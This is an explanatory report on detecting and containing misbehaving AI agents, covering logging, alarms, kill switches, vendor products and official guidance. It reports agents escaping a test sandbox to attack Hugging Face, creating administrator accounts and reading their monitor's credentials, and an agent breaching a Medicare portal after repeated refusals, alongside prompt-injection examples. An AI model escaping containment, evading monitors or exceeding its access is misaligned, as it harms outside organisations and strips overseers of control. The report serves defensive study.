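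In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind that needs only one token of output. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. They argue that most model updates had gone unmonitored because those methods were too expensive.

Such a test can't show whether a change matters for the company's work. To find that out, the company needs its own fixed set of tasks, such as 200 invoices that include some with planted instructions. It should run these tasks regularly and whenever the cheaper test detects a change. They will reveal a large drop in performance but not a small one. If the share of mishandled invoices rose from 0.5% to 1%, the company would expect two failures in 200 instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance.

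*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also recognise unusual-looking test questions and send only those to the original model. Questions that resemble the assistant's normal work make this harder.

If a provider offers a dated version of a model, the company can use that version and test its replacement before switching. If a model changes without notice, the payment rule still works the same way, but the company has no such protection for the wording of a summary or the accuracy of an answer.

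## How quickly can a misbehaving agent be noticed and stopped?

When an agent does harm that no rule forbids, the damage depends on how soon a person or a program detects it and cuts the agent off. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems twice in the summer of 2026. After one attack ended, OpenAI took about a week to identify its agents as the likely source, and the victim of the other attack received no warning for 12 weeks.

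### What to log

Suppose the accounts assistant has paid £4,180 to the wrong account, and Priya's manager wants to find out why. A useful log entry might look like this:

```
time:            2026-10-06 14:31:07
request:         "Pay the October invoice from Harlow Packaging"
requested by:    priya
acting identity: accounts-assistant, token no. 58213
model version:   main model, release of 2026-08-14
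retrieved text:  email 90417, order 2291, supplier record 318
tool call:       start_payment(Harlow Packaging, account ..7731, 4180.00)
policy decision: allowed, account matches register
result:          bank accepted, reference 66120
```

The policy engine allowed the payment because the account matched the supplier register. The investigator would look for an earlier log entry showing a change to the register, and for the email the assistant had read just before that change. Without the retrieved text, they couldn't tell whether the change began with a planted instruction or an employee's mistake. Knowing the model version lets them rerun the task, which they should do several times because the output can vary.

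Such a log is as sensitive as the emails it records, and it may also contain passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes the July attack on the model-sharing site, notes that the log of the attacker's actions referred to stolen credentials. For the accounts assistant, the company can record a token's reference number instead of the token, and keep the full emails in a separate store that fewer people can open.

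An agent or intruder that can edit the log can hide what happened. In joint guidance for companies that run agents, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend sending every prompt, tool call and response to immutable storage, where nobody can change it, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. This conflicts with deleting prompts after a few weeks to protect employees' privacy. Storage that locks each record for a fixed period and then deletes it is a reasonable compromise, but the period has to be long enough. A four-week log would not have helped an organisation that heard about a breach after 12 weeks.

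### Rules, baselines and second models

The simplest detection software applies fixed rules to the log. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. For the accounts assistant, a tripwire could be a fake supplier record that no task needs, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm. Fixed rules raise few false alarms when they describe something that should never happen, but they miss harm that nobody anticipated. Elastic, which sells detection software, claims that its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack, though this doesn't establish that they would have led someone to stop it in time.

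Other software learns a baseline of normal activity and flags departures from it. Baselines made for people fit agents poorly. Priya opens about 30 invoices a day during office hours, while the assistant might open 400 in ten minutes at night to reconcile the month's accounts. Software using a baseline for clerks would flag that as theft. If the company loosened the baseline enough to permit the reconciliation, a hijacked assistant could copy 400 invoices without raising an alarm. Help Net Security describes a similar case, in which a coding agent starts many processes at once and older detection software flags this as abnormal, even though the agent and the software are both working as designed.

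AWS's *Agentic security* adds that the same prompt can produce an acceptable response one time and a policy violation the next, and that agents' behaviour changes as they interact with users and tools. It recommends "living baselines" that adapt. But an attacker who increases the activity slowly can shift such a baseline until the attack looks normal. Comparing each action with the current task would help, because opening 400 invoices is normal for a reconciliation but very odd for a request to pay Harlow.

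A second model can judge activity that is hard to reduce to a rule or a count. Hugging Face uses an LLM to sort security alerts, and it detected the July attack when this system connected several of them. OpenAI is extending a monitor that reads its agents' tool calls and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI claims in its technical report on the attack that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The estimate also doesn't cover how often the monitor would raise an alert about a harmless run, and false alarms are a serious problem when real attacks are rare.

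### Refused tool calls as a warning

A rule that refuses a payment also leaves evidence that something tried to make it. Suppose the accounts assistant's log contains these entries, each following a new email that claims to come from Harlow:

```
Mon 09:12  start_payment    account ..7731  refused: not in register
Mon 13:50  start_payment    account ..7731  refused: not in register
Tue 08:31  update_supplier  account ..7731  refused: needs approval
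Tue 10:04  bulk_payment     account ..7731  refused: not in register
```

A genuine supplier that had changed banks could cause the first refusal, and could cause the second by resending the invoice. By Tuesday morning, though, the same account number has appeared in a different kind of request, so the sender is probably revising the email after each failure. An alarm set to go off after three refusals for one account within two days would do so at 08:31, before the fourth attempt. The company could then hold further email from that sender and search other suppliers' invoices for the same account number.

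The rule has to group refusals by account or sender. If typing errors and outdated orders already cause ten refusals a day, two more would hardly change the total.

An attacker also needs to find out why an attempt failed. If the assistant replies that the account is not in the register, the attacker learns what to try next, so a neutral reply is safer. The alarm would not help against an attacker who practised on their own copy of the product and succeeded on the first try, or one who used a new sender and account for every attempt.

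### Minutes to contain, milliseconds to act

In a guidance chapter in the *2026 Cloud Security Exchange* eBook, Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring delay in "attack surface minutes", or how long a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. The idea comes from dwell time, or how long an intruder goes undetected.

For example, if an update to the invoice-lookup connector introduces a flaw at 10:00 and the company disables the connector at 10:45, that makes 45 attack surface minutes. Breaking down that time shows where it could be shortened. If logs reach the detection software once an hour, an attack could go unexamined for almost an hour, and hiring faster analysts would not shorten that delay. The paper uses the measure to determine when a company should replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring, or manual sorting of alerts with automatic containment.

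They also advise collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are already running while the data accumulates. Thirty days would cover one month-end for the accounts assistant but might miss the end of the quarter, when its work is different. An attack already under way would also become part of the baseline. During that month, the company would depend on controls that need no baseline, such as blocking every tool call that isn't explicitly permitted. The guidance ranks blocking by default as the most important pattern for securing agents.

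Even after the baseline is ready, agents can act in milliseconds, while the proposed measure is in minutes. Suppose a faulty update makes the accounts assistant pay genuine invoices twice. Every payment goes to a registered account, so the payment rule allows it. If the assistant makes one duplicate payment of £4,180 every 20 seconds and the company takes ten minutes to stop it, the company will overpay by £125,400.

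A circuit breaker reduces this loss by suspending an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. If the threshold is two payments for the same order within an hour, and the breaker suspends the agent before the second payment goes out, the company loses nothing. The breaker would also interrupt some legitimate instalment payments, which Priya would have to release. The paper favours suspension over a warning because an agent won't stop and reconsider when warned, as a person might.

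AWS recommends containing some suspicious behaviour immediately and leaving other cases to human judgement. In its description of an AWS-sponsored session on the subject, the SANS Institute sets the aim of containing agents "in seconds, not hours". Many companies fall short of this. Frank Kim, who leads the institute's cloud security curriculum, finds that most students who already run agents are learning how to contain them as they go.

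### What stopping an agent involves

Closing the chat window may not stop an agent, because it can still have valid tokens, open connections and unfinished work elsewhere. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that the company act on four layers at once: revoke credentials and suspend sessions; block outgoing connections; disable tools and freeze the agent's state; and restrict its data while increasing logging.

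A revoked token may keep working until it expires, because some servers check only its signature and expiry time. Making tokens expire after five minutes limits this problem, as long as the company also revokes the refresh token, which can be used to get a new one. Many companies let credentials last much longer. In a survey by the SANS Institute (2026), 74% of organisations ran agents that need their own credentials, and 92% didn't replace those credentials even every 90 days.

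Blocking outgoing connections stops data from leaving while the tokens expire, but the agent could still alter internal records, so the company also has to disable its tools. Freezing the state means saving the context window and other working data before ending the program. If a responder deletes the program first, the planted instruction may be lost with it.

The company then has to deal with what the agent has already done:

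| Completed action | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Prepared a payment | Delete it |
| Queued a payment for tomorrow | Cancel it before the bank's deadline |
| Made a payment | Ask the recipient's bank to return the money, which may already be gone |
| Changed a supplier record | Restore the earlier version and check payments made since the change |
| Deleted the invoice folder | Restore a backup |
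| Emailed one supplier's prices to another | Ask the recipient to delete the email, without being able to verify that they have |

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too, so the guidance recommends keeping immutable copies in storage the agent's credentials can't access. Cybersecurity Compass' *Defending Agentic Systems* describes an agent that found a credential in an unrelated file and deleted a production database, all in nine seconds. If that account is accurate, no human could have intervened in time.

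Irreversible actions have to be checked before they happen. AWS advises requiring human approval for them. A company can also make an action reversible for a while, for example by holding every payment for an hour. The delay would be a nuisance for urgent invoices but would give the detection software time to work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test, ExploitGym, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, looking for solutions to their test tasks. Reports from the two companies give this sequence:

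| Date | Who noticed what | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigated the failure of an internal software service and found that someone had gained administrator control | The service went offline and OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
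| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible | Hugging Face closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and contacted the company | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut back network access |

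The first alarm came two weeks before the attack, so the monitoring tool was not the main cause of the delay. Staff traced the scanning to the right test but let it continue. After the second alarm, they repaired the service and restricted access to it, but the incident response leaders did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

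OpenAI did not connect its own investigation with the Hugging Face attack until the two companies compared credentials. On 17 July, it had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) likewise dates OpenAI's realisation to the conversation on 20 July.

On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 16:48, one agent created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. Revoking the agents' original credentials would not have been enough, because they had created accounts of their own. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 software repositories that they had used to exchange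 messages. OpenAI did not stop all work with the main model involved until 25 July, and it found and shut down another related version on 29 July.

OpenAI's monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. A rule like this would probably have required a pause on 27 June, because the scanning was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

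Thirty minutes is still a long time at the agents' pace. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions Hugging Face reconstructed for each day. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677, an average of one every 11 seconds, or about 160 in half an hour. Many agents carried out these actions between them, so stopping only one would have made little difference.

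Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Its staff used LLMs to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. They tried commercial models first, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an openly available model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

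### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records.

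OpenAI discovered the breach more than a month later, in a review of its models' activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It informed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* explains that OpenAI sent the warning to a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency reported it to specialists at the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre five days later, on 15 September.

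Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and criticised OpenAI for taking "way too long" to inform the government. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, and a fixed rule could detect a series of refusals followed by access to a non-public file.

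By September, it was too late to do much about the original access. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site. Officials consider the harm minor, but the same 84-day delay would have mattered much more if an agent had taken credentials, because the victim wouldn't have known to revoke them.

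### Detection products

Security companies now sell software meant to shorten these delays. CrowdStrike (2026) announced one such product, Falcon Guardian, on 1 September. It says Guardian finds approved and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS computers, blocks the unapproved ones, and links each prompt and tool call to what the computer then does. It also claims that Guardian detects attacks on agents and contains them before they spread. For the accounts assistant, the most useful feature would probably be the link between a planted email and the actions that followed, because an investigator wouldn't have to reconstruct the sequence by hand.

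Guardian extends an earlier product, and SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) identifies enforcement as the main addition. Some promised controls were unavailable at launch. Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* lists access controls for skills and MCP servers as future work and gives a fourth-quarter target for a gateway that would inspect AI traffic.

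CrowdStrike calls the endpoint, the laptop or other device where an agent runs, the only enforcement point with complete visibility of what the agent executes. That is plausible for a coding agent on an employee's laptop, but some agents run on machines the affected organization doesn't control. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not running on the Australian government's computers, and in the ShadowLeak vulnerability the data left from OpenAI's servers. CrowdStrike says Guardian's protection also extends to cloud services and browsers, but a customer can't install software on a provider's own machines.

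The announcement gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or containment time. According to Futurum Group, the performance figures CrowdStrike cited for its security models at the same conference came from its own evaluations. In a more useful test, outsiders would run a month of ordinary agent work with a few harmful actions hidden in it, then measure how many of those actions the product found, how many legitimate tasks it interrupted, and how much damage each agent did before it stopped.

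## Should security controls move to runtime?

CrowdStrike presents Falcon Guardian as part of a larger change in security, from controls that organisations apply before an AI system starts to controls that act while it is running. The argument for this change has four steps:

1. An AI system's behaviour depends on inputs that exist only once it is in use, such as tomorrow's supplier emails.
2. Some attacks will reach the model and work, despite training and filters.
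3. An agent acts faster than people can review its actions.
4. A written policy or a test completed before launch cannot stop an action already under way.

If all four are true, something has to inspect each action as it happens and block the harmful ones. The steps are mostly sound, but they justify adding runtime controls, not dropping earlier controls. They also support some runtime products much better than others.

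### Who makes the argument

Security vendors argue most forcefully for moving security controls to runtime. When CrowdStrike (2025) launched Falcon AI Detection and Response, it called prompts "the new malware" and claimed that attackers now target the layer where AI systems take in text and decide what to do. Palo Alto Networks (2026) warns that an agent working independently may take unauthorised actions, expose data or run up costs, and proposes a gateway that inspects all AI traffic at runtime. In *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point*, Mehta (2026), a founder of the security company Cequence, argues that identity checks and prompt filtering alone cannot prevent misuse.

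Gartner supplied much of the vocabulary. It groups products for managing AI risk under the name AI trust, risk and security management (TRiSM) and divides them into four layers. According to Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a page from a vendor on Gartner's list, governance and "AI runtime inspection and enforcement" are new to AI. The other two layers apply existing kinds of technology to AI. All four support policies the organisation has already set.

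Gartner also popularised the term "guardian agent" for AI-based software that supervises other AI. Gartner (2025) describes three types. Reviewers check output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track actions so that a person or another AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions automatically, so they are the only type that could stop the forged Harlow payment on their own.

In February 2026, Gartner published a market guide to these products. According to The Hacker News (2026), the guide sets mandatory features in three areas: visibility into what each agent does, continuous evaluation of whether it remains secure, and runtime inspection and enforcement. Cato Networks, a vendor, says the guide favours guardian agents that are independent of the platform running the agents they supervise.

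Gartner's best-known forecast, from June 2025, is that guardian agents will account for at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Few companies had many agents to supervise at the time. In a Gartner webinar poll of 147 technology leaders that May, 24% had deployed a few agents and 4% more than a dozen. A newer Gartner forecast, reported by the vendor Astrix, is that organisations will spend 5 to 7% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents by 2028, up from less than 1%. The first forecast is about market share and the second is about budgets, so comparing them doesn't show whether Gartner has become more or less optimistic.

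Both predictions are about what companies will buy, so they are weak evidence that the products work. Vendors also have a reason to publicise them. Monitaur gives away copies of the guide that names it, and other companies in the guide advertise their inclusion, although Gartner says it doesn't endorse any vendor in its publications.

Independent practitioners support parts of the argument. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre and Willison both expect some attacks to succeed, but their main advice is to limit what a misled system can do, which is largely a design decision. Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute is closer to the vendors' position, since his joint guidance with Rittenhouse puts blocking by default first. However, Rittenhouse works for Amazon Web Services, which sells such controls.

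### Who sells runtime security

Large security companies have bought many of the specialists in this field. The details below come from announcements by Palo Alto Networks (2025, 2026), Check Point (2025), CrowdStrike (2025) and F5 (2025), and from SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity*.

| Buyer | Company bought | Status in the buyer's announcement | What the buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
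| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Completed by 22 July 2025 | Model scanning, attack testing and runtime protection |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Acquisition announced | A gateway that can allow, block, filter or redact traffic to MCP servers |
| Check Point | Lakera | Agreement announced 16 September 2025 | Filters for prompts and agents, and attack testing |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Agreement announced 16 September 2025 | Protection for prompts |
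| F5 | CalypsoAI | Completed by 29 September 2025 | Guardrails and attack testing |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Completed by 29 May 2026 | A gateway for traffic between applications, agents and models |

More deals followed in late 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Fiddler AI, which monitors agents and explains their behaviour, and Dreadnode, which tests them for weaknesses, reportedly for a combined $495 million. Vanta, whose software helps companies demonstrate compliance, also agreed in November to buy the agent-security firm Pillar. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) describes a December agreement that would combine F5's control of network traffic with Zenity's information about what an agent is doing. Model developers are buying security companies too. According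 to Infosecurity Magazine's October roundup, Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, which uses hardware protections to run AI on sensitive data.

Several of the buyers are also investing in earlier checks, so these purchases don't fit the idea that security is simply moving to runtime. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack strategies against models, applications and agents before deployment. Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M* reports that Dreadnode's findings will become recommended policies in Falcon Guardian, so a test before launch would help a company write its runtime rules. Eric Moore of Leidos, a technology company that partners with both Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI, also wants security that covers everything from the model file to behaviour in use.

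### How much depends on earlier decisions

The argument's first step is sound, because nobody can test the accounts assistant on an invoice that an attacker hasn't written yet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that many methods for evaluating agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They consider it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably with such methods.

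But a company can make many security decisions before it sees the invoice. The payment rule works because the company has already set up a supplier register, restricted who can edit it, and built a payment tool that takes the account number as a separate field. If the tool instead accepted an instruction such as "pay Harlow as described in the attached email", a policy engine would have no account number to compare. The rules that stopped nearly every attack in tests of ActGov and ROPE depended on similar preparation.

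Design can also make a runtime check unnecessary. If the assistant's credentials can't release payments, no product has to detect a forged release. The agencies also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. For Harlow's invoices, a conventional program that matches each invoice to an order might be enough, with a clerk handling the exceptions.

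A runtime check that relies on an agent's permissions can fail if those permissions are too broad. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write almost anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and a policy engine that checked only the agent's permissions would allow the deletion. A credential limited to patching would prevent it, whoever made the request.

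Even an emergency stop for AI agents has to be set up in advance. Asianet Newsable describes an "AI Kill Switch" that CrowdStrike added to Falcon Guardian in November 2026. It stops agents through a gateway, prevents them from restarting and cuts off their access to the customer's network. CrowdStrike plans to add the ability to end an agent directly on a laptop in a later release. The gateway controls work only on agents that the customer has already connected to the gateway.

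As noted in the fourth step, a written policy can't interrupt a payment, but someone still has to choose the rule that a runtime control enforces. Gartner predicted that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would result from internal policy violations, such as oversharing information or misguided AI behaviour, rather than malicious attacks. According to Polygraf AI, another listed vendor, the 2026 guide makes a similar prediction for agents through 2028. If Gartner is right, runtime enforcement will mostly consist of applying a company's own policies to mistakes, and it will be vague if those policies are. However, the forecast covers the number of transactions, not the losses from them, and one forged payment could cost more than a hundred overshared documents.

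Some attacks succeed before any runtime rule can apply. For example, a model file can run an attacker's code when the harness loads it. A sandbox may limit the damage, but the company would do better to reject the file.

### Which controls the argument supports

The evidence is strongest for the second step, that some attacks will get through. Filters are runtime controls too, and a large part of what vendors sell. But the same evidence is a reason to doubt them, because attackers can also mislead filters.

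CrowdStrike claims that its product can stop prompt injection in real time and cites its research on more than 180 known techniques. The National Cyber Security Centre warns buyers about claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection. A filter may recognise all the known techniques and still miss a malicious email that describes a plausible company policy.

Check Point gives more specific figures for Lakera, claiming a detection rate above 98%, a false-positive rate below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. If a company's agents read a million texts, ten of which contained attacks, a filter with rates of exactly 98% and 0.5% would probably catch at least nine of the attacks. It would also flag about 5,000 harmless texts, or roughly 500 for each real attack. A lower false-positive rate would help, but Check Point doesn't state how far below 0.5% the rate is, which attacks it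 tested, or whether any were designed specifically to defeat the filter.

The last omission matters most because, in tests by Nasr and colleagues, a Protect AI filter performed much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Palo Alto Networks now owns Protect AI, and its current products may perform better, but a buyer should ask for results from adaptive attacks before relying on those products.

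The argument is much stronger for controls that don't have to recognise an attack, such as the payment rule, narrow credentials and egress limits. Vendors sell these too, often packaged with a filter. A company comparing packages should therefore find out which actions each product can block by fixed rules and how much of its protection depends on a classifier.

### Can an AI supervisor keep up?

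Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst behind much of the firm's work on guardian agents, argues that when several agents communicate at high speed, "humans cannot keep up" with possible errors and malicious activity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of actions in a day, which supports this concern.

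The supervisor can be ordinary code rather than another AI system. Code can compare an account number with a register in less than a millisecond, and a planted instruction has no effect on the comparison. An AI supervisor is more useful where no fixed rule applies, such as in judging whether the assistant's summary of a supplier's letter is fair. But it has to read the letter to judge the summary, so an attacker can plant instructions for it there too.

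How much a supervisor adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 2% of an attacker's emails would mislead the accounts assistant and 5% would mislead its supervisor. If these failures were independent, only 0.1% of emails would mislead both. If every email that misled the assistant also misled the supervisor, the figure would be 2%, and the supervisor would add no protection against those attacks. Given only the two error rates, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 2%.

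Gartner's preference for independent guardian agents is sensible for this reason, but buying from a separate vendor may not be enough, because the vendor's product could use the same underlying model as the accounts assistant. The information each system receives also matters. A supervisor that receives only the employee's request, the proposed payment and the register entry has no planted text to follow, but it also can't check whether the letter asked for payment in two halves.

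The agencies accept AI supervision as one layer of security. They suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before execution, and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well. They insist that designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, because an agent could classify its own risky action as routine.

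Holding each payment for an hour would also help human reviewers keep up. But a delay does little to protect a document unless it comes before the document leaves.

### Delay, cost and new weaknesses

A fast filter usually adds little delay. If the accounts assistant takes 20 steps to settle an invoice, and a filter takes 50 milliseconds to check each step's input and another 50 to check its output, the checks add two seconds. An AI supervisor that takes three seconds to judge each step would add a minute. A minute's delay is acceptable for an invoice but might not be for a customer waiting on the phone.

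A supervisor that reads everything the agent reads could also roughly double the bill for model use. Staff time may cost more than either, because someone has to write the rules, investigate alarms and restart legitimate tasks that the controls interrupted. A company can reduce all these costs by checking every payment but leaving harmless steps, such as reading a list of public holidays, to a simpler rule.

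Security products can also create weaknesses. SentinelOne's gateway intercepts every call and response between AI applications and more than 13,000 known MCP servers. It is well placed to block a harmful call, but an attacker who took over such a gateway could read or alter much of the traffic passing through it. The LiteLLM compromise began with a security scanner and spread through a package that many companies use as a gateway. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the tool meant to monitor them.

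Established security companies have flaws in their products too. Check Point's announcement of the Lakera deal appears beneath a banner about protecting against a "VPN Authentication Bypass". A VPN lets staff connect securely from outside the office, and this kind of flaw can let someone connect without the proper login. Each additional security product needs updates and limited access, like any other software.

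A company must also decide what happens when a control stops working. If a failed gateway blocks every agent, work stops, but if it lets traffic through unchecked, an attacker has a reason to make it fail. The agencies recommend safe defaults, so that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and they recommend designing systems to keep some functions running during a failure. The accounts assistant could still look up invoices while the payment check is down, but it shouldn't start payments.

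### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most detailed official position on these questions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with partners from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May.

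The agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the system has weak boundaries between agents, or checks permissions at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
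- **Structure:** a fault spreads between connected agents. One agent might invent a result after a partial failure, and others might then act on it.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused an outcome, because several agents contributed and their logs are incomplete.

These categories describe how agents fail, so they don't match the five risks of prompt injection, data leakage, excessive permissions, compromised components and shadow AI. Shadow AI has no category of its own. The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and it can contribute to failures in several categories.

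Much of the agencies' advice concerns runtime. They want a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for every request. Before each privileged call, an agent should provide fresh cryptographic proof of its identity, which makes a stolen password less useful. Software should automatically restrict the permissions of any agent that behaves unexpectedly. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs.

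The agencies are more cautious about filters, recommending them as part of a set of input controls that can "partially mitigate" common risks. They also ask for work that no runtime product can replace, including threat modelling, attack tests in a sandbox before launch, and a trusted list of outside components. They advise giving an agent more access and independence only as operators gain experience with it. The accounts assistant might spend a month preparing payments that Priya checks, then release small payments to established suppliers.

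The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. A company following this advice would hold payments for an hour, even if its suppliers would rather be paid immediately. It would also accept that the assistant sometimes stops on a legitimate invoice.

The agencies present AI security as an extension of ordinary security rather than an entirely separate kind. They advise organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks and to use established principles such as zero trust and least privilege. *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, from the research firm Forrester, interprets the guidance differently. It argues that existing frameworks are not sufficient and offers Forrester's own as the solution, with 39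 controls in six areas. Forrester sells advice on this framework, which is unrelated to the AEGIS system that Li and colleagues built. An extra checklist may still be useful, since the agencies acknowledge gaps in tools and standards for agents.

### Which rules are binding

The Five Eyes guidance and the lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes common software risks, are advice rather than law, although a regulator or customer could ask a company to follow them. OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first and includes the disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses and excessive agency. A newer list for agents covers risks like hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. A company can use both lists to look for problems, but not to certify that it has solved them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling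 but caution that the 2025 list focuses on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which predates AI agents, is mandatory for federal information systems but optional for most private companies. In 2025, NIST proposed adapting that catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. Its work on agent identity is also at an early stage, so a company that wants NIST guidance now will mostly rely on established documents such as *Zero Trust Architecture*.

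In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223, a technical specification that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and they include monitoring its behaviour as well as testing and supply-chain security. ETSI has since turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, which the Five Eyes agencies list among their resources. The standard is voluntary unless a contract requires a supplier to follow it.

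Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

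That last phrase could reasonably cover a planted instruction, although Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The article also doesn't require a company to buy a runtime product. A provider could meet part of the duty through design and testing, but would find it difficult to detect and respond to attacks without some monitoring while the system is in use.

The EU has postponed the Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would probably be high-risk. An assistant that only pays suppliers' invoices probably would not be, but data protection law already requires appropriate security for any personal data it handles.

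### Matching controls to risks

A company needs controls at every stage, though the most important stage differs by risk. Design has the greatest effect on excessive permissions and shadow AI, because a narrow credential or a good approved tool removes much of the problem. Checks before use matter most for compromised components. The company relies more on runtime enforcement against prompt injection and data leakage, and this enforcement works best when the design defines precisely what to check.

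| Risk | Design | Checks before use | Runtime enforcement | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Keep untrusted text away from decisions about payments | Run adaptive attacks against the complete system | Refuse payments to unregistered accounts; filter simple attacks | Alert staff to repeated refusals involving one sender or account |
| Data leakage | Limit the sources that the assistant can search | Find confidential files that too many people can open | Apply the user's permissions at retrieval; restrict outgoing data | Record which documents the assistant retrieved and where it sent data |
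| Excessive permissions | Give the agent its own identity and let it prepare payments but not release them | Review its credentials, tools and scopes | Check authorisation for every request; require approval for unusual payments | Log changes to permissions and look for access that no task uses |
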